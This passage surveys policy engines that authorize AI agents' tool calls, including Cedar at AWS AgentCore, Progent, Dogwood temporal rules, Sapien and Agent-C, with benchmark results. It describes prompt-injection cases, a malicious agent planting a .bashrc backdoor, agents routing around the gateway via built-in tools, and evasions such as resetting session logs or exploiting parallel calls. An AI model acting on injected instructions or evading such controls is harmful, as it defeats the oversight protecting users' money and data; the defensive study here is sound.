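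Those permissions are access rules by the definition above, since they don't mention the values the user enters. The certified procedure has to check those values. The bank's separate tool for small refunds works the same way. This is a good approach when there are only a few operations and someone can check each procedure carefully.

XACML, a policy language that the standards body OASIS first approved in 2003, lets policies test the values of an operation's parameters. A request can carry attributes of the subject, resource, action and environment, so a refund's amount can be an attribute of the action. XACML also has functions that apply a test to every member of a collection, so it can express the rule about email addresses that Cedar can't. However, a language this expressive is harder to analyse.

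*Macaroons*, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, put the conditions in the credential. A macaroon is a token to which anyone holding it can add conditions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and computes signatures with a keyed hash function H:

- s₀ = H(K, identifier)
- s₁ = H(s₀, "charge = 7731")
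- s₂ = H(s₁, "amount ≤ 40")

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. The agent's harness could start with a general refund token, add these two caveats and give the result to the agent. The agent can add more caveats but can't remove the $40 limit, because it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. When the agent uses the token, the service recomputes the signatures from K and checks that the refund satisfies both caveats.

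OAuth is the standard way for a person to let one application act on their account with another service. Applications traditionally ask for a *scope*, such as permission to read a profile. In the more recent standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out that a scope is too coarse for a request like transferring 45 euros to Merchant A. They add a field called authorization_details, which describes the requested operation as structured data, so the user can approve this payment without approving payments in general.

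The standard gives applications no way to find out which details a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a format for publishing this information, so that applications needn't rely on private agreements. For agents' tools, the Model Context Protocol already requires a description of each tool's parameters.

### Cedar at the gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from those descriptions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action, and its parameters become typed fields of context.input. A parameter described as an integer becomes Cedar's 64-bit integer type, and one described as a "number" becomes a decimal. Cedar's validator can then check policies against the tools' parameters.

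AWS's *Policy Overview* follows one call, a refund of $450, through the gateway:

| Part of the Cedar request | Value in the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | user-123 | Login token |
| Tags on the principal | username "refund-agent", role "admin" | Login token |
| Action | RefundTool__process_refund | Name of the tool in the call |
| Resource | The gateway | The gateway |
| context.input | orderId "12345", amount 450 | Arguments in the call |

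The login token is a JSON Web Token, a signed set of statements about the user. The language model doesn't write it, so AWS argues that the model can't hallucinate or manipulate what it contains. For example, a discount rule can take the customer's tier from the token and the size of the order from context.input. If a letter misleads the model into treating the customer as a platinum member, the tier in the token doesn't change. If customer_tier were instead a parameter of the discount tool, the rule would look almost the same but would use whatever tier the model wrote.

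The resource is always the gateway in this design, so it hardly matters. A separate Cedar integration for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also sets the resource to a fixed value and puts the tool's arguments in context.input, according to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*.

With a fixed resource, the bank loses some of what Cedar can normally do. The earlier rule that forbade refunds to a frozen account tested resource.frozen, which worked because the account was the resource. In AgentCore the account number is only a string in context.input, and policies can't define new entity types or refer to types outside AgentCore's own. The engine therefore has no record of account 552 and can't check whether it is frozen. The bank could list the frozen accounts in the policy and edit it whenever the list changed, or leave the check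 to the refund tool. Brooker's rule about the purchase price has the same problem. The price is in the request only if the tool has a parameter for it, and then the model supplies the value.

The current time is the one piece of trustworthy context besides the token. *Schema constraints* lists context.input as the only context available to ordinary conditions, but AWS's *Policy authoring guide* also describes rules that read the time from context.system.now. Plain Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so rules about them need Dogwood, which AgentCore now also supports.

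The gateway also uses the policies to decide which tools an agent can see. When the agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway knows the principal but not the parameters of any future call. Cedar can evaluate the policies with the unknown values left blank, which is called *partial evaluation*. Take a policy that permits refunds if

username == "refund-agent" && amount < 500

For a user named "John", the first part of the condition is false, so the condition fails for any amount. If no other policy permits refunds, the gateway leaves the refund tool off the list. For "refund-agent", the condition reduces to amount < 500, which some calls could satisfy, so the tool stays on the list.

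AWS claims that hiding tools removes a whole class of risk, because the model can't try to use a tool it hasn't been shown. That seems a little strong, since a prompt injection could mention the tool's name, though the policy engine would still deny the call. Hiding tools mainly keeps the agent from wasting time on calls that would never succeed.

### Rules for a single task

A bank-wide limit of $500 doesn't stop an agent from refunding $400 when the customer asked about a $40 charge. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes a narrower policy for each task. A Progent rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid it, gives conditions on its arguments, and can specify a fallback for blocked calls. A rule for the $40 dispute could look like this:

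```
allow issue_refund
when { charge_id = "7731", amount ≤ 40 },
fallback return "This refund is not allowed."
```

The conditions in Progent's rules can use comparisons, regular expressions, the length of a list and the item at a given position in it. For each tool call, Progent looks up the rules for that tool and applies the forbid rules before the allow rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

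A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before it has seen any material that an attacker could have changed. This policy often permits too little to complete the task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, so the initial policy permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the inbox to be sent on Slack, so the agent needs more tools. But another email in the inbox contains a prompt injection, an instruction to forward everything to eve@evil.com. Both requests for new powers reach the agent as text in an email.

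Progent lets the language model propose a new policy after each tool call, then uses an SMT solver to compare it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the new one allows, Progent accepts the change automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change that allows any call the old policy didn't is an *expansion* and needs approval. Replacing "charge 7731, up to $40" with "charge 7731, up to $30" doesn't need approval. Replacing it with "charge 7732, up to $1" does, even though the new policy allows less money, because it allows calls that the old one didn't. Shi and colleagues call the guarantee that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval *monotonic confinement*.

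Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents doing everyday tasks encounter instructions planted in their tool results. The agents and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Setting on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, all expansions approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

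On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents performed their ordinary tasks about as well as they did without Progent.

The results of 1.0% and 3.9% come from the setting that approves every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, but it also means that monotonic confinement provided no protection in those tests. The improvement came from the policies the language model wrote and Progent's checks of each call against them. Fewer attacks succeeded when Progent automatically refused every expansion than when it approved them all. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so asking a person about each expansion might not be too burdensome.

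A comparison between Progent and a defence called tool_filter is directly relevant to the difference between access rules and action rules. The latter defence asks a language model which tools a task needs and removes the others, but doesn't limit the arguments of those that remain. It let more attacks through than Progent and made the agents less useful. Shi and colleagues attribute this to tool_filter having to either block a tool completely or allow every use of it. That is plausible, but Progent also updates its policy during the task and tool_filter doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting arguments.

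Progent's own developers reported these results. An outside assessment in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent doesn't address attacks on an agent's text output. It also warns that malicious tool results may cause the update mechanism to relax the policy by accident. Requiring approval for expansions is meant to prevent this, but it only helps if the approver notices the problem.

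### A decision function and a public contest

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes an open specification called the Open Agent Passport for the same point of control. Its decision function is

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call and P is the agent's *passport*, a signed credential that lists the agent's capabilities and limits. Π is a *policy pack*, a set of rules for one kind of operation. D is the decision to allow the call, deny it or escalate it to a person, and L is a signed log entry. Software in the agent's framework holds each call until it receives the decision.

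The procedure applies access rules and action rules separately. It first checks, without using the parameters, that the passport is active and lists the capability the call needs. It then finds the policy pack for that capability and applies each of its rules to the parameters. The pack for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies the call if the amount exceeds the passport's limit for one transaction, or if the currency or reason code isn't on the permitted list. As in Cedar, the rules have no loops or recursion, so evaluation always finishes. The specification includes an option to escalate, but the reference implementation doesn't have it yet.

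Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, compared with none of 879 under a restrictive policy. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system and ran the contest. Participants chose which level to attempt.

The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't change the policy engine's decision. It provides much less evidence about rules on parameters. The paper describes the restrictive policy as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", and a rule that denies every transfer would also have stopped all 879 attempts. Elsewhere the paper describes this level as permitting transfers to listed recipients within a limit, which doesn't fit that description. Across the whole contest, 1,453 of the 2,419 denials were for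 a capability the agent didn't have. Another 412 were for a forbidden recipient, so some rules on parameters had an effect. A more informative test would have let the agent make useful small transfers and measured both how many attacks succeeded and how many legitimate transfers the policy blocked.

Rules on parameters also depend on knowing who is asking. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that requires a fresh cryptographic signature on every user message. The gateway applies the policy of whichever user signed the latest message, regardless of any claim in the text about who is in charge. Kodathala examined nine incidents from a study of agents with email, chat and shell access. By his analysis, the gateway would have blocked all nine, and a policy that checked only the arguments would have blocked four. He designed both the gateway and the comparison, so the exact numbers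 deserve some caution. The reason for the gap is still convincing, because if only the owner may delete a file, a perfect rule about the file's path doesn't help when the system mistakes a stranger for the owner.

In tests with two agent frameworks, Kodathala also found that when the frameworks' built-in shell, file and web tools remained available, the model used those for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

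### Translating agent rules into Rego

Agent developers don't always need a new policy engine. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present Omega, a system for running agents on cloud computers whose operator they don't trust. Its policies consist of conditions about the destination of a message, the function it calls and the values of the arguments. A refund rule could be written roughly as

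refund :- functionIs("issue_refund") ∧ le(argVal(amount), 500)

where le means "less than or equal to". Omega's compiler translates such rules into Rego, the general-purpose policy language from the earlier speed comparison, and an existing Rego engine evaluates them outside the agent. The translated rules read fields from the messages that agents send to tools and to each other. This supports the view that tool calls don't need a new kind of logic, since a small vocabulary for agents can sit on top of a language that people already use for other kinds of policy.

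In one of Bodea and colleagues' examples, a malicious agent tries to give an outsider control of the computer by adding a line to .bashrc, a file of commands that run when the user opens a shell. The user can limit which files the agent may write to or what it may write in them. Limiting the files seems more reliable, because one rule against writing to .bashrc covers every backdoor in that file, whereas to limit the contents the user has to anticipate how the attacker will write the backdoor.

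In another example, a user asks the agent to transfer $125 to a seller, and an injected instruction tells the agent to increase the amount by $1,000. A transfer of $1,125 might be normal for this user on another day, so a general limit low enough to stop it would also block legitimate payments. Omega's policy for this case requires the user to confirm the transfer, whatever the amount. Progent would use the user's request to write a rule allowing exactly $125. In both cases, the correct amount depends on what the user wanted, which the tool call alone doesn't show.

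## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

A tool call doesn't show what happened before it. Suppose the bank's agent asks to refund $40 on charge 7731 in two separate conversations, and a supervisor has already approved the refund in only one of them. The bank wants to permit only the approved refund, but the two requests have the same principal, action, resource and parameters. A *stateless policy* is one whose answer depends only on the current request and the data supplied with it, so it has to treat the two requests alike.

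The gateway could track approvals and add a field such as context.approved for Cedar to test. But as with a daily limit, the hard part of the rule would then be in the gateway's code, including what counts as an approval of this refund and how long the approval lasts. A *temporal condition*, which refers to earlier events, puts that part back in the policy, where the compliance team can read it.

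### Earlier rules about history

In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described the *Chinese Wall* policy, which is meant to prevent conflicts of interest in financial firms. A consultant may start with the files of any oil company, but once she has read one company's files, she loses the right to read its competitors' files, without any action by an administrator.

Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet applied a similar idea to programs in 2003. Many systems at the time decided what a piece of code could do by inspecting the functions that were still waiting for it to finish. An untrusted function that had already returned didn't count, even if it had chosen the file that trusted code was about to delete. Abadi and Fournet instead made a program's rights depend on all the code that had run so far:

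new rights = old rights ∩ rights of the code that runs next

Running untrusted code therefore shrinks the program's rights, and they stay that way unless trusted code explicitly restores them.

Moritz Becker and Sebastian Nanz designed an authorisation logic in which granting a request can add or remove facts. Granting a refund on charge 7731 could add the fact refunded(7731), and the policy could refuse refunds on any charge already recorded as refunded. Because requests can change the state, someone also has to check what a sequence of them could lead to, and Becker and Nanz gave an algorithm that searches for sequences leading to a particular result. Jagadeesan, Marrero and colleagues (2005) had already listed history-sensitive access control among the issues that any declarative approach to access control has to address.

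### Dogwood's events and operators

AWS released Dogwood, its language for temporal conditions, as open source in late July 2026. A Dogwood rule looks like a Cedar rule with an extra clause, *when temporal*, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. The clause tests a log of events. In AgentCore, as AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains, each tool call can produce up to three kinds:

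- A *request* event records an authorised call and its parameters.
- A *response* event records that the tool returned successfully, with both the parameters and the output.
- An *error* event records that the gateway denied the call or that the tool failed.

The log also includes a request event for the call that the engine is currently deciding, which turns out to matter a good deal.

Four operators cover most rules:

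| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| formerly within 1h E | An event matching E happened in the past hour |
| F since within 1h E | E happened in the past hour, and F has held ever since |
| count | The number of matching events in a period |
| sum | The total of some parameter over the matching events in a period |

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example that permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same number of the same stock within the past hour. The bank could adapt it as follows, with the names of the actions shortened:

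```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    Action::"request_approval"::response {
      eventResource: resource,
      input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,
      input.amount: context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The names to the left of each colon refer to the earlier approval, and those beginning with "context" refer to the current refund. The rule requires the approval and the refund to have the same charge and amount. The bank's original approval tool took only a charge number, so approval for a $40 refund would also cover a $400 refund unless the bank added the amount as a parameter. A separate rule must permit the approval tool. Otherwise the gateway would deny every request for approval and the log would never contain a response.

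Here is one session under this rule:

| Time | Call | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Refund $40 on charge 7731 | Deny | No approval yet |
| 10:05 | Request approval of $40 on charge 7731 | Permit | The separate rule applies, and Maria approves |
| 10:10 | Refund $400 on charge 7731 | Deny | The approval was for $40 |
| 10:12 | Refund $40 on charge 7731 | Permit | The approval matches |
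| 10:13 | Refund $40 on charge 7731 | Permit | The approval still matches |
| 11:06 | Refund $40 on charge 7731 | Deny | The approval is more than an hour old |

The bank presumably doesn't want to permit the refund at 10:13, which pays the customer twice. The "since" operator can prevent this if the condition becomes "no refund on this charge has completed since an approval within the past hour". This condition holds at 10:12 but not at 10:13, so each approval works once, much like a consumable credential in linear logic.

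Two-person approval is harder because, as AWS warns, "count" counts events, not people, so two approvals from Maria would satisfy a rule that requires two. InfoQ lists an operator in the open-source language that counts distinct values, which could solve this if the approval tool returned the supervisor's name.

Temporal conditions also help with facts that the gateway doesn't hold, such as whether an account is frozen. The bank could require a lookup within the past minute to have returned "frozen: false" for the account. The model still chooses which account to look up, but the answer comes from the tool's recorded output. AWS uses the same method to stop an agent from transferring money to an account number it made up, by requiring an earlier lookup to have returned that number.

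### The logic underneath

These operators come from *metric first-order temporal logic*. "Temporal" means formulas can refer to different moments, "metric" means they can limit the time between those moments, and "first-order" means they can use variables for things like charges and amounts.

Suppose the log consists of points 0, 1, 2 and so on, and τᵢ is the time of point i. Then "F since within w E" holds at point i if there is some point j ≤ i such that

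- τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ w,
- E holds at j, and
- F holds at every point after j, up to and including i.

"Formerly within w E" is the special case where F is always true. According to InfoQ, Dogwood defines its convenient operators as macros over a small core of this logic.

AWS's rules for sums include a variable for the amount of each transfer and a second for the point in the log at which it occurred. If a rule used only the amount, two transfers of $1,000 would be counted as one, because a logical sum ranges over distinct combinations of values.

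Which temporal rules a system can enforce depends on whether it can suppress actions, cause them, or both. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies enforcers that can do both. A gateway that only permits or denies calls can suppress a refund but can't cause one. Suppressing actions is enough to enforce *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, so that every violation occurs at a definite moment. One example is "no refund without an approval", because the gateway can refuse the refund that would violate it. To enforce a duty to act later, the system must also be able to cause the action.

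To evaluate a temporal condition, Dogwood turns it into a field of the Cedar context. The interpreter works out from the log whether the condition holds, stores the answer in that field, and then runs Cedar as usual. For the refund at 10:12, Cedar in effect evaluates

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.condition_1 };
```

with condition_1 set to true. This is the same workaround that the bank could have programmed by hand. Cedar's decision is still stateless, but the rule for filling in the field is now part of the policy.

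### Three transfers at once

Agents often issue several tool calls in parallel, and a rule that works when they arrive one at a time can then fail. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which a policy caps transfers at $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has settled. An author could total the transfers that have completed, which means summing response events and adding the current amount, or could total the ones the agent has requested:

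| Transfer | Completed, plus this one | Answer | Requested, including this one | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | Permit | $2,000 | Permit |
| 2 | $2,000 | Permit | $4,000 | Permit |
| 3 | $2,000 | Permit | $6,000 | Deny |

With responses, every transfer looks like the only one, and $6,000 leaves the bank. With requests, the total stops at $4,000.

The single-use approval rule has the same weakness. It checks that no refund has *completed* since the approval, so two simultaneous refunds can both pass. A better repair than changing "response" to "request" is to add a forbid rule that applies if the log contains more than one refund request for this charge. The log already includes the current request, so changing the word would make every refund block itself, while the added rule applies only when there is a second request.

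If a rule counts requests, a refund that fails because the payment system is down still counts, and the agent can't try again until the window has passed. Subtracting error events to fix this would be dangerous, because AgentCore also records an error when a policy denies a call. An agent could then raise its own allowance by proposing huge transfers that the gateway refuses.

### Limits of the event log

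With temporal conditions, evaluation time can depend on the length of the log as well as the size of the policies. AWS keeps this manageable by limiting AgentCore to 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and a window of at most 24 hours. Because of the 24-hour limit, the bank can't use a temporal condition to limit refunds per month. It also can't build a proper Chinese Wall, because a consultant's conflict of interest lasts longer than a day, and the pair of forbids AWS uses to make two actions exclude each other works only within the window.

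Temporal conditions also fall outside Cedar's analysis tools, and according to InfoQ this is why the developers made Dogwood a separate language. An analyst could replace each temporal condition with an unknown true-or-false value and analyse the rest. This would confirm that an ordinary forbid rule blocks a $40,000 refund whatever the agent's history, but it wouldn't reveal that two temporal conditions contradict each other and so can never both be met. In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to find conflicts between an agent's rules before deploying them to AgentCore or to a sandbox. It is unclear from Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) whether this covers temporal conditions.

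A more practical problem is that AgentCore evaluates a temporal condition against the events of a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. Anyone who controls the identifier can start a new session with an empty log. If the bank's rule requires an approval before a refund, the gateway will refuse the refund because the new log contains no approval. But if the bank wrote a forbid rule that applies after three transfers, the agent can make three more. AWS says such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller.

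The bank should therefore generate the identifier in code that the language model can't influence. Even then, a customer who opens ten conversations probably gets ten sessions, so a limit per customer or per charge has to rely on a record outside the session, such as the bank's own database. When the bank adds or updates a temporal policy, the active sessions end and their totals reset to zero.

Anyone running Dogwood outside AgentCore first has to build a trustworthy log. According to InfoQ, the requirements in AWS's repository include reliable timestamps, authenticated events and strict separation between customers' histories. AWS recommends its free interpreter only for exploring and testing the language.

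### One limit shared by several agents

Limits become harder to enforce when an agent delegates work. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and asks two other agents to help, permitting each to buy one. Each helper obeys its own limit, but together they buy two items.

A shared session can prevent this in some cases. When one agent calls another entirely through AgentCore's own components, in a single AWS account and region, AgentCore passes along a token that links their actions, so one temporal condition can cover the whole chain. If the request passes through other software, the bank has to add code to that software to forward the token.

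Zhou and Zhang's more general answer is for the system to *reserve* part of the limit before each operation. Let L be the limit, u the amount already spent and r the amount reserved for operations in progress. The system permits an operation of size a only if

u + r + a ≤ L

and adds a to r in the same indivisible step. Suppose two agents each want to refund $3,000 under a shared limit of $5,000. If the check and the reservation were separate steps, both agents could pass the check while r was still zero. When the system performs them together, whichever agent comes second finds $3,000 already reserved, and the system refuses its refund. When an operation succeeds, its amount moves from r to u, and when it definitely fails, the amount becomes available again. Summing requests in Dogwood is a crude version of this, in which a failed operation keeps its reservation until the window ends.

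Sometimes nobody knows whether an operation succeeded, for example because the connection dropped before the response arrived. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the reservation until the service confirms the outcome. They also recommend giving every attempt at the same operation the same identifier, so that the service can detect a repeat.

Databases and payment systems have long used these techniques, but the techniques depend on a retry repeating the original request. An agent that gets no answer to a $3,000 refund request may instead send two refunds of $1,500, or use a different tool. The new calls won't have the old identifier, so the service may pay twice. If the original reservation is still in place, though, the two new refunds would bring the total to $6,000, so the $5,000 limit would stop at least one of them.

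### Sapien's policies for a whole task

Dogwood's rules apply to every conversation, so they can't depend on the fact that this customer asked about charge 7731. Progent's rules are tailored to the task, but each one constrains a single call. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built mostly at Google, whose policies describe the permitted *sequence* of calls for one task. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts.

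The policies are regular expressions, the notation programmers use for text patterns, with tool calls in place of letters. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", and an asterisk means "any number of times". Two vertical bars mean that the agent must do both parts but may interleave their steps. If a customer asks for a refund on charge 7731, the policy might be:

```
get_charge(charge_id="7731")@charge
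  . request_approval(charge_id="7731")@approval
  . issue_refund(charge_id="7731", amount=PREDICATE(ok))

def ok(amount):
    return (approval.result.approved
            and 0 < amount <= charge.result.amount)
```

The names after the @ signs are variables that store each call and its result, so the function ok can compare the refund with the original charge and check that the supervisor said yes. Sapien permits a call only if the calls so far, including this one, could begin a sequence that fits the expression. It therefore blocks a refund requested before the approval, and it blocks a second refund because the expression contains issue_refund only once.

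Some tasks depend on instructions that the agent has yet to read. If a user says "do the tasks on my TODO list", nobody can write the whole policy in advance. Sapien's policy permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves a hole after that step, marked "defer". Once the list arrives, the language model writes a policy for the tasks on it, and Sapien inserts this into the hole. If an attacker can edit the list, the new part of the policy may permit what the attacker wants. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has chosen to take instructions from the list, so editing it is no different from tampering with the user's request. Their argument is fair for a list that only the user can edit, but less so for a shared page.

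The policy can ask a language model a yes-or-no question about conditions that ordinary code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker may fool that model, but the damage is limited because the answer can only narrow what the rest of the policy permits.

#### Following the policy with an automaton

To enforce a policy, Sapien compiles it into a *finite automaton*, a set of states connected by permitted calls, where each state marks a point in the task. A call can fit more than one path, so Sapien keeps a list of possibilities, each with a state and the values of the variables.

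In one of Tiffany and colleagues' examples, a user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with an email search, and the policy doesn't restrict the search terms. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. It still has two after the agent searches for "Acme". Then the agent tries to forward email 9. The policy requires the forwarded email to be an Acme invoice found by the forwarding subtask's search. Only one possibility meets this condition, so Sapien permits the call and drops the other possibility. If neither had met it, Sapien would have denied the call and reported the failed condition to the agent.

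Because every argument has a value by the time Sapien checks it, the conditions can be arbitrary Python functions. Tiffany and colleagues contrast this with formalisms for static analysis, which allow only simple equality tests so that questions about a policy remain decidable. Sapien therefore supports almost no policy analysis. Even evaluating a request may never finish, since a Python function can loop forever.

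Sapien doesn't move to the next state until an approved call returns. If the harness checked two parallel refunds before running either, both could fit the same step of the policy, so the harness should finish one before checking the next.

### How well Sapien worked

Tiffany and colleagues compared agents with a Sapien policy, agents with a *tool allowlist*, and agents with no policy. For the allowlist, a language model chooses the permitted tools at the start of each task but doesn't restrict their arguments or order. The comparison used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Toolathlon. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks across four settings, each with 11 to 28 tools. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, often with dozens of steps, and more than 600 tools.

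The tests used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. In each test, the same model acted as the agent and wrote the policy. All four models attempted every AgentDojo task. Gemini 3.8 Flash also attempted all of Toolathlon, but the other three attempted only 20 randomly chosen tasks from it, to save money.

Sapien rarely prevented the agents from doing their work. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, agents completed one to five fewer with Sapien than with no policy, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 without. In the full Toolathlon run, the success rate with Sapien was within 4% of the rate with no policy. Failures often came from a wrong guess about the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as written in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as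 "London Luxury".

To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then asked whether the policy permitted *any* sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every language-model check, and that any hole filled from attacker-controlled text permitted everything. This is much stricter than planting a prompt injection and seeing whether the model falls for it, as in Progent's tests. An agent with no policy blocks no attacks by this measure. The other results were:

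| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon (20 tasks), allowlist | Toolathlon (20 tasks), Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

The AgentDojo columns cover 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The Toolathlon columns cover only 40 attacks per model, so one attack changes a result by 2.5 percentage points, and the differences between models may not mean much. On all 212 Toolathlon attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 64.6% with Sapien and 32.4% with the allowlist.

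A simple allowlist already blocked more than four-fifths of the AgentDojo attacks, because many of them needed a tool that the task didn't, so Sapien's results there are less impressive than they look. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at the tools each task needs. An allowlist can do little about such attacks, and Sapien's advantage is largest on them.

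It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from history. Sapien restricts both the arguments of calls and their order, while the allowlist restricts neither. Sapien's policy writer also got a second call to check its work, and the allowlist's didn't. A fairer test of history would have included policies like Progent's, which set conditions on arguments but don't track earlier calls. The refund example does show that some rules need both argument conditions and history, because the correct amount may not be known until an earlier call returns it.

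More than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text, such as changing a rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. A rule about which file the agent may write to can't prevent this. On Toolathlon, the other 16% succeeded because the policy was looser than necessary, for example because it named a folder instead of a file.

Sapien's main drawback is the time it adds. On the full Toolathlon run, writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task, and a task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy. Checking a call against the ordinary conditions took less than a millisecond. On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, it followed only 17 of 54 blocked calls with a permitted one. In the other cases, the policy had often blocked the one action that the task required.

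### Checking calls while the model writes them

Agent-C, introduced in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), predates Dogwood and Sapien but intervenes at an earlier stage. A developer writes rules about the order of calls, and Agent-C translates them into logical formulas. While the language model is writing a tool call, an SMT solver checks whether adding it to the history would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model go back and choose something else. With open-weight models, it can make the model redo just one argument. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this needs, so Agent-C has those models generate a whole new call.

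Agent-C's rules can also query the current state of the tools' data. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, an agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the database shows that the order belongs to that customer. In another, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money there, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Agent-C compared the requested method with the one on record and blocked the refund. Dogwood and Sapien could apply this rule only if an earlier call had returned the original payment method.

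Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. *Conformance* measures how well the agents kept to the rules, and *utility* measures how many tasks they completed while doing so:

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
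| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Among open-weight models, average conformance was 37.8% without protection. It was 73.8% with DynaGuard, which uses another language model as the judge, and 82.3% with AgentSpec, which checks rules while the agent runs.

The 100% conformance score is not very surprising, because Agent-C refuses every call that breaks the rules. A lower score would have meant a bug or a rule that failed to capture the written policy. The gain in utility is more informative, since a system could also reach perfect conformance by refusing everything. Part of that gain may come from how utility is defined, because a task that an unprotected agent completes by breaking a rule doesn't count towards its utility.

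Agent-C's 100% and the 93–95% of AgentDojo attacks that Sapien blocked measure different things, so they don't show that Agent-C is safer. Kamath and colleagues measured whether agents followed rules that the developers had already settled on, while Tiffany and colleagues measured whether rules that a language model had just written left room for an attack. If the rules do leave room, an agent can follow them perfectly and still carry out the attack.

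## Duties, changes and approvals that a permit or a denial cannot express

An agent that never calls a tool complies with every Cedar policy and with Sapien's and Agent-C's rules. If the bank also wants its agent to answer every customer who disputes a charge, none of these systems can make it do so, because their enforcement points can only allow or block a call, however expressive the policy language is.

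### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out this limit. He considers a monitor that watches each step of a running system and halts the system if the next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way. The monitor knows what has happened so far, but not what the system will do later or what it might have done instead. Any policy it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

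- The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the policy rejects the beginning of a run, it rejects every continuation too. The run might stop at that point, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- If the policy rejects a run, it already rejects some finite beginning of that run. Otherwise there would be no moment at which the monitor could step in.

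A policy that meets all three is a safety property, such as "no refund without an approval".

"Every dispute is eventually answered" is a *liveness property*, not a safety property, meaning that any finite record can still go on to satisfy it. Even if a dispute has been open for a year, the agent could still answer it tomorrow. The monitor therefore never has grounds to halt the agent, and halting it would only make an answer less likely.

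A permit-or-deny rule can come close to enforcing the duty to answer a dispute. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the only action the seller may take is to provide the service. The bank could similarly refuse all the agent's other calls until the agent answers the open dispute. But the agent can still stop working, just as Schneider's seller can keep the money and do nothing.

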